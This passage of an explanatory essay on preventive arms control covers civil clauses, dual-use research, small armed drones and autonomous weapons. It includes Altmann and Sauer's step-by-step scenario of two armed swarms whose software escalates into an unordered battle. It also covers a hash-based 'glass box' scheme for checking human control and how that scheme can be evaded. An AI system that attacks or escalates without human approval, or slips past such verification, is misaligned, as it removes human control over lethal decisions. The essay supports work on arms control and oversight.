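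Later events have supported that warning. In 2003 Hagen and Scheffran judged that no other country had nearly as much experience with interception in space as the United States. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, as did India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Other countries detected the tests, as Hagen and Scheffran would have expected, but no treaty prohibited them. In 2019 Scheffran again listed a ban with multilateral satellite monitoring among the options, along with traffic rules and legal immunity for peaceful satellites.

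### Civil clauses

Scheffran supports civil clauses, in which a university or institute commits itself to purely civilian research. The Allies imposed the first postwar clause in 1946 on the Technical University of Berlin, which had contributed to the V2 rocket. About 70 such clauses exist in Germany, which has some 400 universities and colleges.

Brosius and colleagues explain that university civil clauses differ a good deal. Some only name peace as a goal. Others prohibit military research, a rule that is easy to apply but overlooks the possible military uses of basic research. TU Darmstadt requires researchers to weigh such uses ethically instead of banning them outright. This takes more work than a ban, but it is closest to ambivalence analysis because someone has to examine what a project could lead to.

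Scheffran wrote in 2025 that the clauses cannot keep civilian research free of military relevance, but that they can raise the barrier to military research and strengthen peaceful alternatives. The German armed forces have long taken what they needed from openly published civilian work, and a clause does not stop that. It has more influence on who chooses the research questions and whether the results stay public.

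The 1954 convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, rules out work for military requirements. The physicist John Ellis recalls in Altmann and colleagues that one set of talks broke up after the prospective partners revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN does cooperate with some institutes that also do military research, but fences separate the civilian and military sides of these institutes, and only the civilian side may take part.

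FONAS defended the civil clauses in February 2025. It warned that funding for dual-use research creates grey areas in which scientists find it harder to choose purely civilian work. Without the clauses, each researcher would have to make the ethical decision alone, while grants and career incentives favoured military topics. FONAS also expected secrecy rules to exclude foreign researchers, and it called for a stricter separation of civilian and military research.

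### The case for closer cooperation

German and European policy has been moving the other way. In 2024 the German government's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation recommended reconsidering the strict separation of civilian and military research, and ending it where appropriate, so that each could benefit from the other's results. The European Commission made a similar case in a white paper that year. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, an expert report, goes further and recommends "dual use by design", in which researchers consider both uses from the start. It says this would benefit Europe's security, competitiveness and prosperity, and proposes ethics and safety committees with a system for reporting incidents.

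The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI names Ukraine as an important influence, because its forces have systematically brought civilian technology into military procurement, above all for drones. Germany's Science Council, which advises federal and state governments, said in 2025 that the existing military research institutions could not deliver quickly enough. These are serious arguments for a country that expects to have to defend itself soon. Brosius and colleagues doubt that Russia can attack Germany, and much of the dispute depends on that judgement. They would leave any necessary military research to industry, contract institutes such as Fraunhofer and the armed forces' own universities.

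FONAS may also overstate the damage to science. American military agencies have for decades funded research intended for both civilian and military use, and American universities have still attracted scientists from all over the world. On the other hand, the argument from speed doesn't show that universities must give up civil clauses, since armies can already use the results universities publish.

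The clauses are nevertheless losing support. Bavaria banned them in 2024, and its constitutional court upheld the ban in March 2026, though it struck down a duty to cooperate with the armed forces. The German Rectors' Conference defended strict separation in 2024, partly because funding agencies had no workable definition of dual-use research, but in April 2026 it supported closer links. The EU reserved its main research programme, Horizon Europe, for civilian work, but a regulation of December 2025 made an exception for military and dual-use start-ups. The European Commission has also proposed opening the programme more widely to dual-use projects from 2028.

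Dual use by design is a more basic problem for Scheffran's method than the loss of a clause. If researchers plan for both uses from the start, they have no reason to create a point where the civilian and military paths divide, and some reason to avoid one.

### The test of general-purpose software

Software creates the same difficulty even if nobody plans a military use. A rescue service can use a program that recognises objects in camera images to find people in a flood, and an army can use it to find soldiers in a wood. An analyst could measure the program's accuracy, its speed or the computing power used to develop it, but a better score helps both users. None of these measures has a threshold like 20% enrichment, beyond which the civilian user has little to gain.

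Civilian and military versions of the program differ in their training data, the equipment they are connected to, and the customer. A supplier could leave pictures of tanks out of the training data, but a buyer can add them later at modest cost. Governments can set thresholds for the chips that run the software, which are at least physical goods, but fast computers, like the program, have both civilian and military uses.

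Export controls have partly adapted by covering users and purposes as well as listed goods. EU rules also cover transfers by email or cloud storage. But SIPRI researcher Héau (2025) finds that universities have trouble applying export controls, and calls for stronger controls on such intangible transfers. The rules exempt basic research, which officials can identify using a nine-level scale of technical maturity. Levels one and two are usually exempt. SIPRI doubts that this scale will be as meaningful once early research is already done with military uses in mind.

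Brosius and colleagues suggest another test, whether the researchers may publish everything. If neither the sponsor nor an ethics committee sets limits, they consider the risk of one-sided military misuse to be low. Open publication prevents one army from having the program to itself, but it also makes it available to every other army and to armed groups, so the test is much better at detecting secrecy than danger.

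The other parts of ambivalence analysis remain more useful. Anyone can still ask who pays for a computer vision program, who will use it, and whether a version limited to one civilian task would be enough. But the clearest technical boundary between civilian and military use is now the point where engineers connect the software to a weapon, which happens much later than the early research Scheffran wanted to address.

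## How has the approach been applied to robots, drones and autonomous weapons?

Drones are often where engineers connect civilian software to a weapon, and some armed drones begin as hobby products. Scheffran has written about drones in general terms. In his paper for the 2019 proceedings edited by Reuter and colleagues, he describes wars in which armed forces network and automate the battlefield on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. He expects the same technologies to make weapons smaller and to bring war into neighbourhoods, homes and even human bodies. The division between soldier and citizen then matters less, partly because vehicles, power grids and the internet can be both weapons and targets.

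Scheffran's section of Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) adds the example of Germany's 2025 coalition agreement, in which the coalition promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and named artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, including armed ones, among the technologies it wanted for the armed forces. Scheffran proposes setting limits early, as he does for rockets.

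In both texts, Scheffran identifies problems but does not apply the criteria to a particular drone or propose a limit on its range, size or software. His colleagues, above all Altmann at TU Dortmund, carried out the detailed studies.

### Very small robots and missiles

Altmann began with machines that hardly existed, in studies of microsystems technology (2001) and nanotechnology (2005 and 2006). He worked out what weapons the tiny components then in research might make possible, and judged them by the criteria of preventive arms control. One such weapon was a pencil-sized missile, which would have to be accurate to within centimetres to do much damage.

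He proposed a ban on missiles and mobile "micro-robots" below a size limit of 20 to 50 centimetres. With the physicist Mark Gubrud, he also recommended prohibiting all armed uninhabited vehicles, with narrower bans, for example on autonomous attack, as a fallback. A size limit is easy to verify because an inspector can check it with a ruler. It would affect few civilian uses of small missiles, mainly weather rockets and lifelines for stranded ships, but many civilian uses of small aircraft. No government took up the proposals.

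By 2019 some of these weapons were on sale. Mathias Pilch and Altmann, also writing in Reuter and colleagues, compare the Hellfire missile on large American drones, which weighs at least 45 kilograms, with the Pike, which weighs 0.9 kilograms and fits a rifle's grenade launcher. The Switchblade, an American drone, weighs about 2.5 kilograms with its launcher. A soldier carries it in a rucksack and steers it by video into a target up to 10 kilometres away. Armed groups had built cruder drones, and in 2018 militants in Syria attacked Russian bases with 13 drones.

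Pilch and Altmann planned a project that the German Foundation for Peace Research funded from September 2019, according to TU Dortmund's *Preventive Arms Control for Small and Very Small Aircraft and Missiles*. They would first list existing systems, then project their properties 10 and 20 years ahead, and finally apply the criteria and look for limits. For the inventory, Pilch, Altmann and Suter defined small aircraft as those below 2 metres and very small ones as those below 0.2 metres in *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft*. *Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* (Altmann, Pilch and Suter, 2021) reported that their database held 152 types from 27 countries in May 2021, of which only 24, from 10 countries, were armed.

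In *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, Altmann and Suter consider armed aircraft possible down to centimetre sizes and missiles down to a diameter of 10 or 20 millimetres. Both could carry only very small destructive payloads. These sizes are somewhat less extreme than those in the plan, which included aircraft and missiles of a millimetre or less. Civilian work on mobile devices helps to shrink the components, and cheap production would allow swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their movements by software.

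The 2019 plan warned that small armed aircraft could endanger arms control, destabilise the military situation and give terrorists new tools. Before the assessment began, the plan predicted that it would find strong dangers under at least one criterion. That prediction was probably right, given how low the threshold is. The inventory is more informative than this conclusion because it shows that most small drone types were still unarmed in 2021, when a limit on arming them would have affected ten producer countries.

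Any such limit also needs to define what it covers. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Can the use of unmanned systems be regulated?*, Neuneck describes unmanned aircraft as reusable machines that loiter over an area, mainly for reconnaissance, and excludes missiles, torpedoes and mines. The Switchblade doesn't fit this definition because it loiters like a drone but destroys itself like a missile. A treaty that covered only reusable aircraft would miss the one-way attack drones that both sides now fly in large numbers in Ukraine.

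### Autonomous weapons and the arms race

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, examined weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator. Unlike a weapon's size, this ability is not visible. Altmann and Sauer concentrated on arms-race stability and crisis stability because other scholars had already written a good deal about law and ethics. They believed no autonomous weapon was operational yet, so they drew on Cold War history and on experience with remotely controlled drones.

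That view depends on how one distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic ones. Some ships have long carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Altmann and Sauer call these guns automatic because they repeat a fixed program in a controlled setting and fire at objects. By their definition, an autonomous weapon would move through an open environment for a long time and could attack inhabited vehicles, buildings or individual people. They concede that many systems fall in between, such as a defensive gun that also fires back at the source of a shell.

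They argue that the technology could set off an arms race because it spreads easily. A nuclear weapons programme needs ores, centrifuges and years of state effort, and export controls can obstruct it. Autonomous weapons use parts that the car industry also buys. The price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The rest is mostly software, which is easy to copy and steal. Ten countries already had armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and any of them could plausibly add some autonomy.

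In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, described the security dilemma almost exactly. He said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to a machine, except where things happen faster than humans can react, but that it might have to decide how to compete with a rival more willing to delegate them.

### How two fleets could start a battle by themselves

Suppose two states in a severe crisis have stationed armed swarms close to each other. The escalation that Altmann and Sauer fear could run as follows:

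1. Commanders on both sides expect the faster swarm to win. Contact with an operator can take a few seconds and a considered decision takes minutes, so they have authorised the software to return fire.
2. A sensor in swarm A picks up a glint of sunlight, and the program classifies it as the flame of a rocket.
3. Drones that wait for confirmation may be destroyed before they can fire. The program therefore orders part of the swarm to attack within a fraction of a second.
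4. Swarm B's sensors register a real attack, and its program counter-attacks, as its designers intended.
5. Program A takes the counter-attack as further evidence of aggression and commits the remaining drones.
6. Officers learn of the battle when it is under way or already over. Both sides have data that seem to show the other attacking first, and their governments have to decide whether to retaliate.

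Only the second step involves an error. After that, both programs work correctly, but the result is still a battle nobody ordered. Engineers can test their own swarm thoroughly, but they can't test it against the enemy's secret software.

Altmann and Sauer point to a harmless case of the same kind. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used programs to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price just below the competitor's, and the other about 27% above. Each round raised both prices by roughly a quarter, until the book cost $23.7 million and one of the sellers intervened. This is the unstable case in Richardson's equations, in which each side reacts strongly to the other and nothing restrains them.

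Automated trading played an essential part in the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse of American share prices. Automatic trading halts stopped the slide. A stock exchange can impose such halts because all traders must follow its rules, but no authority can impose them on two hostile armies. During the Cold War, the safeguard was time, because when early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack after detecting sunlight on clouds or running a training tape, officers had perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to discover the mistake.

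Swarms could also encourage deliberate attacks because they put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, may be cheap, and can come from many directions at once, which makes defence difficult. A few hundred grams of explosive would do little to a bunker, but could destroy an antenna or kill a political leader. Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms that threaten nuclear missiles, their command systems or the submarines that carry them. Even a small chance that such an attack would work could make a nuclear state more nervous in a crisis.

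The scenario remains a conjecture, and it applies only where both sides have such weapons, as its authors acknowledge. Armed forces also have a reason to keep people involved, since a faulty program could destroy friendly units faster than anyone could stop it. Another objection is that the loss of a drone kills nobody, which may make restraint easier. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected deaths would be disproportionate. But he had hours to decide, and his decision would have come too late if software had launched the American response.

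### Proving that a human decided

An agreement to keep humans in control of weapons would be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft. The only difference may be one checkbox on the operator's screen. During the Cold War, inspectors could count tanks and missiles, as Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt recalls in Reuter and colleagues. Inspectors learn little from counting weapons whose abilities depend on software. No government is likely to let foreigners read that software, and if one did, its technicians could install a different version minutes after the inspectors left.

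Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed in 2013 to check individual attacks afterwards. Altmann and Sauer adopted the idea, which works like this:

1. Every relevant weapon system records the sensor data and the commands that pass between the weapon and its operator. The most important part is the short period up to and including the order to attack.
2. The state keeps this record, so its military secrets stay at home.
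3. A device called a "glass box", with hardware and software that all parties know, stores the time of the order and a "hash" of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
4. If another state suspects an illegal autonomous attack, it can ask for the record. The accused state hands it over in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation.
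5. Investigators calculate the hash again. If it matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record since the attack, and they can examine whether a person chose the target.

The glass box prevents later forgery rather well. However, it cannot show that the data were genuine when recorded, or that the operator did more than press "yes" for every target the computer suggested. A state could also build some drones without the device. And a record that investigators open weeks later cannot stop two swarms from escalating in seconds, unless the prospect of an investigation has kept governments from deploying the swarms.

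Jamming also complicates any strict rule on human control. An operator can approve a target at the last moment only if the drone has a working radio link. Armed forces want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam that link, so such a rule would remove one of autonomy's main advantages.

### A ban and its alternatives

Altmann and Sauer favour a binding ban on the deployment and use of autonomous weapons. It would prohibit a military practice and leave the underlying technology alone, as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does. They considered three other options and rejected them:

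| Option | What it would do | Altmann and Sauer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Pause development and deployment to allow more study | Dual-use technology makes it very easy to undermine |
| Code of conduct | Encourage good practice and national legal reviews of new weapons | It is not binding and does nothing for stability |
| Agreement among leading powers | Keep swarms apart and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets | The powers would have to give up too much military capability |

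Their reasoning is uneven, because the ease of cheating that counts against a moratorium also counts against a ban. They reply that a ban might offer enough benefits for governments to pay for proper verification, which is possible but unproven. The third option deserves more credit than they give it, because it directly addresses the most dangerous case and a state that fears for its own missiles has a reason to accept it. A power that won't agree to keep its swarms away from nuclear weapons seems unlikely to agree to have no autonomous swarms at all.

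Supporters of autonomous weapons reject the aim itself. They argue that a machine feels neither fear nor stress, can hold its fire because it need not protect itself, and may one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript. Critics answer that computers cannot yet make this distinction reliably, that nobody can put a machine on trial, and that leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm violates human dignity. Better software may weaken the first objection, but it would not remove the danger of escalation, because two swarms that comply with the law of war can still misinterpret each other's actions.

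Software that can't be checked also makes states more afraid that others will cheat, and Schörnig notes that this fear can prevent an agreement that every party wants. He thinks new technology could help somewhat, for example machine learning that distinguishes earthquakes from nuclear tests. But such methods can't detect a change to a drone's software, because the change emits no signal for them to analyze.

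### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the blinding laser protocol. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The latest mandate for a group of government experts, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) report, was to draw up elements of an "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

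The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026, after talks chaired by the Netherlands. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had worked to weaken it.

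Support for a treaty was broad by then. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states voting in favour, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. During the convention's review conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In 2017 Altmann and Sauer had counted 19 governments that wanted a ban, which is a narrower demand than binding rules.

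The conference nevertheless failed to open treaty negotiations. It decided on 20 November that the experts would keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the consensus rule. The Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March 2026 that this could happen and called it a risk. A separate treaty could set a clear standard quickly, but the states with the most advanced programmes could stay out. It might also be fragile. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

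### Is it still preventive?

It is too late for preventive arms control of armed drones in general. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer thought that autonomous weapons could follow very soon. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them as already a reality and spreading fast. In Ukraine, some small drones can follow a target to the end after jamming has cut their radio link. An operator usually picks the target first, so these drones fall between remote control and autonomy.

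Dickow and Hansel want limits before procurement at the latest, so by their standard a treaty that starts from the 2028 text would come too late for such weapons. It would be ordinary arms control, because factories, stocks and trained users would already be in place. Altmann's definition allows more preventive limits, because it depends on whether armed forces have introduced a particular technology or system. Such limits could still apply to large swarms that fight each other without human approval, armed aircraft a few centimetres across and autonomous vessels that hunt nuclear submarines. A single treaty could cover both existing and future systems, as with chemical weapons.
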